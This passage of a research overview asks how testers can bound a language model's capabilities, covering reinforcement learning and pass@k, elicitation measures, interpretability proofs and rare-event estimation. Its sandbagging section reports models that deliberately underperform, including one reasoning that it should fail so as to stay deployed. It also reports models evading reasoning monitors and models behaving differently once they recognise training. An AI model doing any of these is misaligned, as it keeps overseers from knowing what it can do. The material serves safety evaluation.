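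Cai and colleagues gave more direct help to five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, training each in three rounds. In each round, they sampled 256 answers per problem and chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it didn't solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to these problems, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. The models trained with the teacher solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models hadn't solved in 256 samples, but failed on 38 that the originals had solved.

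This is good evidence that a small amount of outside help can make a large difference, since each model saw at most about 60 worked solutions. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning alone. The original models' scores are also suspiciously low. A DeepSeek model scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one sample and 16.7% with 256, although DeepSeek had reported 86% for the same model on the same exam. The set-up probably hid much of that model's ability, so part of its gain may have come from recovering ability it already had. The averages also hide a result that is awkward for both sides. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the teacher-assisted version achieved.

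### Agents that can search

Sampling a model without tools can also miss abilities that training with tools would bring out. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of this film?", an agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If it can search only once, more attempts won't help unless it already knows or guesses part of the answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pass@(k,T), the chance of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of searching in each.

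They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions, then tested it on 100 questions of each of three kinds, with 64 samples per question. On two-step questions like the one about the director, the number it could solve with up to five searches rose from 77 to 81. It solved five questions that the original model could not, and failed one that the original could solve. With a single attempt, it was slightly less reliable than the original. A third model, which learned by imitating expert solutions to the same 200 questions, solved only 73.

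Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning expanded the agent's abilities, and that the expansion is specific to tasks with dependent steps. Their counts don't firmly establish either claim. Six questions with dependent steps changed outcome after training, five of them for the better, but a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time if each change were a coin toss. On mathematics problems without tools, which they used as a control, three questions changed in each direction. Questions that needed two independent searches also split five to one. Combining the two kinds of search question gives somewhat better evidence for an expansion, but no reason to think it is specific to dependent steps. The evidence that reinforcement learning did better than imitation is stronger, since the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine two-step questions that the imitator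 couldn't, and the reverse happened once.

| Study | Starting models | Help during training | Samples per problem | Result at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | mostly base models | marks for right answers | 128 to 1,024 | original level or ahead |
| Sun and colleagues | one instruction-tuned model | marks for partly right programs, then for perfect ones | 128 | from 0% to 100% |
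| Cai and colleagues | five base or post-trained models | worked solutions, then marks for right answers | 256 | up 9.8 points |
| Zhai and colleagues | one instruction-tuned model | marks for right answers, with a search tool | 64 | from 77 to 81 questions in 100 |

These results are compatible. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong marks mostly makes a small model more reliable at what it could already do in a few hundred attempts. With partial marks, a teacher, or much longer training, the model can go well beyond that. A chess experiment suggests how both can happen at once. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human games and then on puzzles. Because a chess position has few legal moves, they could estimate the probability of each one before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles,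 training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) therefore barely changed. The base model still mattered a great deal, since models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

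### With unlimited samples, every model has the same boundary

Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems that it would solve at least once with unlimited samples. Taken literally, this definition is useless as a ceiling. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero at each step, so ordinary sampling gives every finite text some chance of appearing. Any problem whose answer fits within the length limit is therefore inside the boundary, whether the model is the base model, the trained model or a network with random weights. A network that chose uniformly among 100,000 tokens would write a particular 500-token proof with probability 10^-2500, which is still above zero. Under this definition, training can never expand a model's abilities.

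Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually solve every problem, but reply that their base models found right answers within 128 or 1,024 samples, which is a practical number to draw. This is a fair reply, but it replaces a limit on what the model could solve with unlimited samples with a limit that depends on how many samples are drawn.

Some texts do have no chance of appearing under the sampling setting Yue and colleagues used. This common setting, top-p 0.95, keeps only the most likely tokens at each step that together make up 95% of the probability. But a tester can remove this limit by changing the setting. Training could also bring back a discarded token by making it slightly more likely, and it would be odd to call that a new ability. Zhai and colleagues' explanation of their result has the same difficulty. They think training shifted probability among strategies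 the agent already had, without adding many new ones. Such a shift can change what turns up in 64 samples but not what would turn up in infinitely many.

A capability boundary becomes informative once it specifies a number of attempts. A tester might count a problem as within reach if the model has at least a 50% chance of solving it in 256 attempts (pass@256), which requires a success rate of about 0.27% per attempt. This threshold, together with the prompt, sampling settings and tools, defines a test-budget ceiling for the base model. To turn it into a ceiling for models trained further from that base, the tester would also need to know how much training can raise a success rate. Sun and colleagues' factor of four thousand is a lower bound on that increase, based on one model and one family of puzzles.

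### Telling surfacing from teaching

A model that has an ability but doesn't show it poses a different risk from one that lacks the ability, even if both score zero. Someone might bring out a hidden ability in an afternoon with a few examples, while a missing one has to be supplied from a source such as a large set of examples or a better model. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much information a model needs before it succeeds.

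One measure of how much further training adds is the number of parameters it has to change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned models while leaving all but a few randomly chosen parameters fixed. Training just 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, ten thousand parameters take up only 20 kilobytes, which can hardly contain a complex skill. This suggests that most of the skill was already in the model.

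Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting information instead. Their measure is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Measured in bits, the sum is the cost of telling the model all the answers as it learns. The last term is what the same number of new answers would still cost at the end. The difference is how much the model has absorbed that is useful beyond the training examples.

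Excess description length measures how much information a model absorbs from training. It is the model's total loss over the training examples minus what that total would be if every example had the final loss. On questions with four possible answers, an even guess has a loss of 2 bits. If a model needs only five examples, with losses of 2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 bits, and its final loss is 0.1, the measure is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 bits. If another model's loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.1 over 1,000 examples, the measure is 1,050 − 100 = 950 bits. If the answers were random, a model that kept guessing evenly would lose 2 bits per question both during and after training, so the measure would be zero however long it trained.

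A single example can do so much because it may only need to show the model which task to perform. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which can be correctly answered with "4" or "a simple addition problem". A model that can already add needs one example to learn which kind of reply the tester wants. Teaching a new ability tends to take many examples. If a task depends on 50 separate concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all, and the benefit of each further example can grow until the model has nearly all of them. This is consistent with the experiments in *Bits That Count* (2026), which covered tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Surfacing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and sometimes took only a single example.

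Setting a ceiling requires showing that a model lacks an ability, and both measures, like all tests, are better at showing that it has one. If ten examples or a hundred parameters bring out an ability, it was very probably already there, but if they don't, different examples or a better training method might. Both measures depend on the training method, so they give only an upper limit on how much information is needed. Excess description length is also an average over a set of questions, so a rare skill barely affects it, as with average loss. A tester worried about such a skill has to use questions that require it.

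Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* to look for behaviours that models rarely show. They trained only a random fraction of the weights in a small add-on to the model, using examples of the suspected behaviour, and divided the resulting score by the score from training the whole add-on. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was known to claim on certain prompts that it had run code when it hadn't. When they trained 5% of the add-on's weights, this behaviour reached 64% of its full score. Angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which an extensive search of prompts had not found in the model, reached 0%. The method needs the right fraction of weights, because the model learns nothing if too few are trained and learns every behaviour if all of them are.

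All the models in these tests could produce the behaviours, so the method measures how readily they do so, and a low score doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. Its use of controls carries over to tests of ability. A tester who finds that a model picks up some skill from 50 examples learns much more if a similar model, known to lack the skill, needs 5,000. The same kind of fine-tuning can undo deliberate underperformance.

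### When anyone may retrain the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take the copies back, and a ceiling measured by prompting is of little use. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to surface a latent ability, so testers should at least fine-tune the model on good examples of the feared task. Sampling the base model many times also helps, because a rare success shows that reinforcement learning has something to amplify. But the Manufactoria result means that testers shouldn't skip the training even if every sample fails.

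If the original model lacks an ability, the limit on further training depends on what the people retraining it can supply, such as a checker that gives partial marks, a collection of expert solutions, or access to a stronger model. The available models change quickly, and one released next year could write worked solutions that nobody can supply today. Training this year's model on those solutions could then teach it more than is possible now.

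A defensible ceiling for an open model has to specify the training resources used to test it. A tester might report that fine-tuning on 10,000 expert solutions with 10^21 operations, followed by reinforcement learning with partial marks, left the model below some level on a given task. That result is a working bound on what people with no more than those resources can get from the model, and it should lapse when a better teacher or a larger set of solutions becomes available.

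## What if the model does not try its best?

If a model still fails after a tester fine-tunes it on expert solutions, it may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, which means performing worse than it could. It might do this because of an instruction, its training or its own reasoning about what a high score would lead to. A tester who concludes that the ability is missing is assuming that the model was not sandbagging.

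*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two early experiments. In the first, researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did so on questions it otherwise answered correctly. In the second, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. It scored lower than without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

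Anyone reading the second model's reasoning would have caught it, but that safeguard is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could underperform on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI wrote in a longer safety document, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on some safety-related tasks. His remark is a suspicion, and OpenAI's result comes from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring.

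A developer can also deliberately lower a model's performance. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would silently degrade its model Claude Fable whenever a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. An outside tester measuring Fable's skill at AI research could have mistaken this degradation for a limit of the model.

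### Seeing more than the examiner

Ahmed Mahran proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an examiner who only observes behaviour cannot rule out this kind of underperformance. He describes an agent, whether a model or an examiner, by the inputs it cannot tell apart. Inputs that look the same to the agent form a group, and the groups together make up its partition. The agent must reply in the same way to every input in a group. One agent is finer than another if each of its groups lies wholly inside one of the other agent's groups.

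Suppose an examiner has four cards: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. She can see their colours but not their shapes. She shows a model one card, and the model passes if it replies with a card of the same colour. The table gives the replies of three models, the first of which can tell all four cards apart.

| Card shown | Model that sees colour and shape | Model that sees only colour | Model that sees only shape |
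|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | red circle | red circle | red circle |
| Red square | red circle | red circle | red square |
| Blue circle | blue circle | blue circle | red circle (fails) |
| Blue square | blue circle | blue circle | red square (fails) |

The model that sees everything can ignore shape and reply exactly as the colour-only model does. The shape-only model's weakness will always show, because it can't tell a red circle from a blue one and so gives both the same reply, which must be wrong for one of them.

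In symbols, let P_A(s) be the group into which the examiner puts input s, and P_B(s) the group into which a finer model puts it. The finer group determines the coarser one, so there is a function h with

P_A(s) = h(P_B(s)).

If a colour-only agent replies with E(P_A(s)), the finer model can give the same reply by computing E(h(P_B(s))). Nothing similar works in the other direction, because knowing that a card is red doesn't determine its shape.

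A pass therefore sets a floor, since the model must at least tell red from blue, but not a ceiling, since it may also see shapes. An examiner whose better glasses let her see shapes can raise the floor if the model cooperates. But if the model that sees shapes keeps giving its old replies, it now fails on both squares, just as the colour-only model does, and she still can't tell which of the two she is testing. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that it cooperated.

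It is easy to assume without noticing that a model tried its best on a test. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which rested on a model's inability to scheme against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the model might have been sandbagging, so its test results were only lower bounds on its abilities. The safety case gave no reason for ruling this out.

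Mahran's theorem concerns whether a system can tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A photocopier would pass the examiner's test because it gives a different output for every card, but it has no other skill. Language models can also copy their input. Mahran accepts that, by his definition, such a system is never coarser than its examiner, so its wrong answers come from a lack of competence rather than from confusing two inputs. The half of the theorem that exposes weak models therefore seldom applies to language models. The half about imitation does apply, but it shows only that suitable replies exist. To give them, a model would have to know how a weaker model behaves and be able to compute that model's answers.

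The theorem also assumes that agents have no memory, so that the same input always gets the same reply. Randomness is a smaller problem, because a model that confuses two cards and answers at random will pass on both at most a quarter of the time, and asking again soon exposes it. But the theorem does not cover an agent that keeps notes from one question to the next, or a model whose weights have changed, which Mahran counts as a different agent. Fine-tuning might therefore recover performance that a fixed model withholds, and researchers have tested this on models they trained to underperform.

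### Does training restore withheld performance?

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. Since they had the password, they knew how much ability was hidden. They then tried to recover it without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information.

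Demonstrations from a mediocre model worked less well. The locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its full ability, however many solutions it was trained on. The results of reinforcement learning depended on how often the locked model already succeeded. When that rate was too low, training recovered none of the hidden ability, for the same reason that base models learn nothing from problems they always fail.

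Prompting alone can sometimes recover a model's hidden abilities, as it did on multiple-choice questions in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). On a programming task in the same paper, only fine-tuning worked on the models that the researchers had made hardest to unlock.

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, one on many kinds of task and the other only on hacking exercises. A second team had to find those two. In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. They were right about one of the five models. They were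 confident that only one of the five was fit for release, and it was the one that underperformed on many kinds of task.

In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, they trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution to one problem. This raised the widely underperforming model above the level it reached with its password. The testers ran out of time to train on the hacking exercises, but Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration also restored the other model's performance. Even so, the testers were right about only two of the five models.

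They did badly because honest models also improved. After a single demonstration, one of them gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the testers' trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles. Part of these gains may be luck, because the testers kept whichever stage of training scored highest. Suspicion also caused false alarms. One of the five models was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing, and the testers put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, though the rules of the game encouraged confident answers. Mahran's theorem predicts this kind of error, since a test for weakness will flag honest weak models and miss a good imitator.

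False alarms matter less to someone estimating a ceiling, who needs the highest score and not the reason for it, than to a developer who wants to know whether a model is deceptive. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. But the score after training can overstate what was hidden. The password raised the hacking model's score by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one game, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

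A correct demonstration also has to exist. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, studied what happens when the only teachers are weaker than the model. They trained one of OpenAI's open models to give plausible wrong answers, then tried to recover its ability in mathematics, science and programming. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that fine-tuning on a very weak teacher's answers recovered only 40% of the model's performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the model to write wrong answers that convinced the teacher. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered between 88% and 99%.

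That success depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When it could tell them apart, it answered well during training and underperformed again afterwards. With the very weak teacher, the share of performance recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Developers may find it hard to keep models from telling the difference, because newer models are better at recognising tests.

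Reinforcement learning can also fail to bring out an ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that hid their abilities in biosecurity and AI research throughout reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on examples quickly restored those abilities.

In all of these experiments, people had trained or instructed the models to underperform. Behavior added recently may be easier to remove than behavior that developed during the original training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models and found that those trained with a password from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those given one later. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that reasons about its situation might respond to training in ways that a password-locked model doesn't.

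### Limits on people and limits on the model

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Josh Clymer distinguishes two kinds of harm that testers may want to bound. The first is harm people could do with a model by prompting it, building scaffolds for it or retraining it. The second is harm the model might do by itself if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

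To bound what people could do with a model, testers must be at least as capable as the likely attackers, much as Barnett and Thiergart argue. Clymer gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model. The comparison still holds if the model underperforms for both testers and attackers.

The bound also assumes that the model and the available methods stay fixed. While the weights stay on their own servers, developers can repeat the tests when somebody publishes a better scaffold or training method, and withdraw the model if the results are alarming. If they plan to make the weights public, the testers would have to anticipate what anyone in the research community could get the model to do, including people who work on it years later.

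To bound what the model might do by itself, testers need a version of it that performs at least as well as the real model would in use. Clymer describes two ways to get one, each with its own assumptions.

| Method | Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt a version trained to help with any request | Testers have listed the ways in which it might underperform | The list is incomplete |
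| | Training it to help has removed all of them except targeted sandbagging | Another kind of underperformance appears only on a few tasks |
| | Targeted sandbagging is unlikely | The model can work out when underperforming would pay |
| Fine-tune it on the dangerous task | If it would underperform on the test, it also does so in training | The test includes a kind of task that the training left out |
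| | Training penalises underperformance | People can neither demonstrate nor grade the best performance |
| | Training removes what it penalises | There are too few examples, or the model never tries the better approach |

Clymer's list of reasons a model might underperform includes an aversion to harmful tasks and a habit of answering as a person would. Training the model to help with any request should remove the aversion, provided the training includes some harmful requests. But this training might not correct a model that sandbags only where a low score matters most.

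Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks deals with that problem only if the training covers the right ones. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, the model may still sandbag on a single test task. A low score on colluding with another AI system, for example, wouldn't show that the model can't collude if that task was left out of the training. In the auditing game, training the widely underperforming model on one kind of question raised its scores on other kinds, but the hacking model improved on hacking only after a demonstration of hacking. Training on the feared task as well avoids this problem, but may teach the model something it couldn't do before.

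A capability ceiling depends most on the premise that training penalises underperformance. Fine-tuning on human solutions penalises it only if those solutions are as good as the model's best. With reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise the model's best work, not match it, and they could spend a week checking what it wrote in five minutes. So the premise can hold for a model somewhat better than its graders, but not for one so much better that they can't tell its best work from its second best.

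It can also fail for a model that is worse than people overall. A model might recognise the author of an anonymous account from the writing style, which a hurried human tester would be unlikely to do. The model's best method may also differ from a person's. On one set of AI research problems, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, and Clymer suggests that agents might do worse if they copied human demonstrations.

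How serious this is depends on the task. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can grade a proof that no person could have written, so a developer can reward a model's best work without understanding it. Nobody has a comparable checker for a year-long research programme or a plan to deceive a government. The experiments with weak teachers offer some hope for such tasks, but Ryd and colleagues could measure how much ability they had recovered only because their questions had known answers.

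Clymer points out that every experiment of this kind can show only that training recovers a level of performance somebody has already seen. Greenblatt and colleagues could measure the hidden ability by typing in the password. Testers have no such reference point for an ability that no one has observed in the model, so a ceiling on it depends partly on assuming that the model cooperated.

### Signs that a model is holding back

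How often models fail to try their best depends on how easily they could sandbag without anyone noticing. When Clymer wrote, he thought models could barely do the reasoning this requires, but Astra's results have weakened that defence. Clymer also suggests checking whether a model solves hard problems but misses easy ones, which would be a reason for suspicion.

Psychologists can test for faked memory loss by checking whether a person scores well below chance. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about 1% of the time. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models that had been told to underperform, the models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right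 answers. So although a score far below chance is good evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose, a score at chance doesn't show that it is trying its best.

Odd patterns have also become a less dependable sign of sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij et al. (2025) had only "mediocre success" training a model to answer as a weaker one would. By the end of that year, Taylor and colleagues had a model whose scores and transcripts did not look suspicious to the testers. Adding random noise to the weights can sometimes help, because it may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the ability. In the auditing game, it raised scores by about 9% on average where models were underperforming and by 4% where they weren't, a difference too small and inconsistent to rely on.

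Another sign would be a break in a trend, such as a new model that scores well below the curve its predecessors followed. This check works only for abilities that follow a regular curve, and many do not. If a whole series of models had underperformed from the start, the trend would show no break.

Clymer's strongest reply is that a model's low scores stand out if it sandbags on only a few tasks, and that developers are more likely to train the habit away by accident if it sandbags on many, since they put great effort into making models better at useful work. The auditing game fits this fairly well. Before they could train the models, the testers correctly suspected the one that underperformed only on hacking, but not the one that underperformed widely. The second model's performance recovered when they trained it on almost any task. Their suspicion of the first model was little help in practice,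 though, because they also suspected all three honest models.

The trade-off is weakest for abilities that developers have no commercial reason to improve and for which a low score wouldn't look odd, because nobody knows the normal level. Clymer's example is a model's ability to alter its own internal activity to mislead the tools researchers use to inspect it.

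## Would understanding the internal mechanisms give a ceiling?

Understanding a model's internal workings may not be enough to establish its capability ceiling. A tester who could work out the model's abilities from those workings would not need the model to cooperate, but working them out could still be difficult. Nothing is hidden about the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, yet people needed decades to find out what it could do.

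The Game of Life runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Conway guessed that no finite starting pattern could grow forever, and offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this by the end of 1970. That November, a team led by Bill Gosper won the money with a "gun", a pattern that stays in place and fires a small moving pattern every 30 steps. Dave Greene built the first pattern that makes a complete copy of itself in 2013. Adam Goucher found the first simple pattern that travels like a chess knight in 2018, 36 years after Elwyn Berlekamp predicted one. People have also built working computers out of Life patterns, including one that runs Tetris.

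Some limits follow from the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A cell affects only its neighbours, so nothing can spread faster than one cell per step. But no procedure can always tell whether a given pattern will ever appear from a given starting position, for the same reason that none can always tell whether a program will stop.

Anyone with a language model's weights can write out the arithmetic that turns a prompt into a probability for each next token, so the model's rules are as open as those of the Game of Life. But people lack a shorter account that would let them predict what the model can do without running it on every prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such accounts by working out which parts of a network do what.

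### How much an explanation shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much this kind of understanding helps in proving how well a model performs. They trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million such lists, so a computer can try them all, and the models got 99.92% right on average. They wanted to know how little computation they would need to prove that the models were nearly that accurate.

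All the models work roughly the same way. A model gives each number a weight that more than triples each time the number goes up by one, so 50 gets about 40 times the weight of 47. It then copies the numbers towards its output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers in the list hardly matters.

This explanation allows shortcuts. If a model is right about 50, 12, 12, 20 and about 50, 30, 30, 20, and about a few similar lists, it must also be right about 50, 12, 30, 20, because it works with a weighted average. A program therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers. Bolder shortcuts replace whole tables of numbers inside the model with simple approximations. The proof then has to assume that whatever the approximation leaves out harms the model's accuracy as much as it possibly could. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these four:

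| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation, with approximations | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick for limiting the errors | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantee falls only because of what the proof fails to capture. With some cruder approximations, the guarantee fell to 0.0003%. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

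These guarantees are floors. They give a minimum accuracy, averaged over lists drawn evenly from a fixed set. The same method could in principle produce a ceiling, because the theorems have the form

average of f ≥ b,

where f can be any score with a formal definition. Let s be 1 when a model succeeds at some feared task and 0 when it fails. Choosing f = 1 − s gives

average of s ≤ 1 − b.

But the proof now has to assume the opposite worst case, that every unexplained part of the model helps it succeed. If the explanation is too incomplete to give a b above zero, the ceiling is 100%.

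A useful upper bound on a large model would also need a formal definition of success, which is hard to give for most of the tasks people fear. The bound would have to cover the best prompt and not just the average one. Even if the average success rate across the 10^5000 possible thousand-token prompts were 10^-5000, one prompt could still work every time. The bound would also have to cover long runs in which the model uses tools and reads its own notes. And since a proof of this kind applies to only one set of weights, an elicitation ceiling would need a further argument for every set that the permitted retraining could produce.

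### Why the proofs have stayed small

Progress since 2024 has been slow. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that work out the result of applying two rearrangements of five items, one after the other. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and gave weaker guarantees for the rest.

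People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this. It uses a crosscoder, which redescribes a network's activity across many layers as a list of simpler features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of one type but none for the whole model. The paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models".

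The trouble is how errors build up. If ε is the most the description can be wrong by after one layer, the limit after the next is

K · ε + δ,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and δ is the new error it adds. Suppose every layer adds 0.01 and can at most double what it receives. After ten layers the limit is about 10, a thousand times the error from any one layer. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't use that fact unless somebody can show why they do. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem within a single layer, and they suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why the errors stay small.

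Other work makes narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing and modifying models so that claims about their parts are easier to check, and explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a mechanism found on one input also holds for nearby inputs. As an example, it uses such a proof to remove unneeded parts from a model with 1,218 parameters.

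AI systems that can write very long checked proofs may remove the need to do this work by hand, and such a proof would be valid even if no person could follow it. But these systems can't make a patchy explanation complete or prove a false bound.

### Estimating what is too rare to see

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with a weaker alternative, estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded their project, has pursued this idea for outputs too rare to show up in testing. To establish by sampling that a model has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, a tester would need about three billion straight failures. An estimate based on the model's internal mechanisms might take much less time.

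*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tried this on transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed the models random text of a specified kind, such as strings of Python code, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. To get the true answers, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs.

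One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

P(event) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0].

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x. If the event occurs in 10% of the new samples, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times as likely as before, the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. The other approach uses the model's internal activity. Wu and Hilton recorded the final internal activity on each input, split every record into two parts, and combined each first part with each second part. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic if the two parts vary independently.

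Importance sampling and methods that look inside the model both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because a search for inputs can fail completely. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, so a search would give an estimate of zero for that output's probability. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 2^-256 without any search.

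An estimate of zero from a search is therefore much like a failed test. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining internal records tended to give overestimates. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. It was often more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but recombining could do better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as anyone setting a ceiling should.

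The Alignment Research Center came closer to replacing sampling with reasoning about the weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). Its method calculates how a simple network transforms a whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer, without running the network on any of them. For a network with four hidden layers, the estimates were within about 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. With a similar amount of computing, plain sampling could draw only 5,695 samples. But the networks had random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks. Training adds structure to a network, and handling that structure is an open problem. The researchers conjecture that this kind of reasoning can match any method of estimation if it can use the network's training history. They call the conjecture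 bold because it implies that people could work out how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

The methods that have reached larger models rely less on understanding. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model's whole reply to a fixed prompt has some property, using an altered copy of the model that produces the property more often. They tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters on events as rare as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to check, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest events. The estimate can still be too low if the altered copy misses one of the ways the event can happen.

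In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) made forecasts without using the model's internal activity. They measured how likely each of 900 prompts was to draw out dangerous information, fitted a curve to the highest values, and extended it to 90,000 prompts. Of their forecasts about misuse, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The models were commercial ones, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the prompts came from the same source, so the forecasts don't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt.

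### When a search finds no mechanism

If researchers examine a model for the mechanism behind a dangerous skill and find nothing, they might argue that the skill requires this mechanism, that the model doesn't contain it, and that the model therefore lacks the skill.

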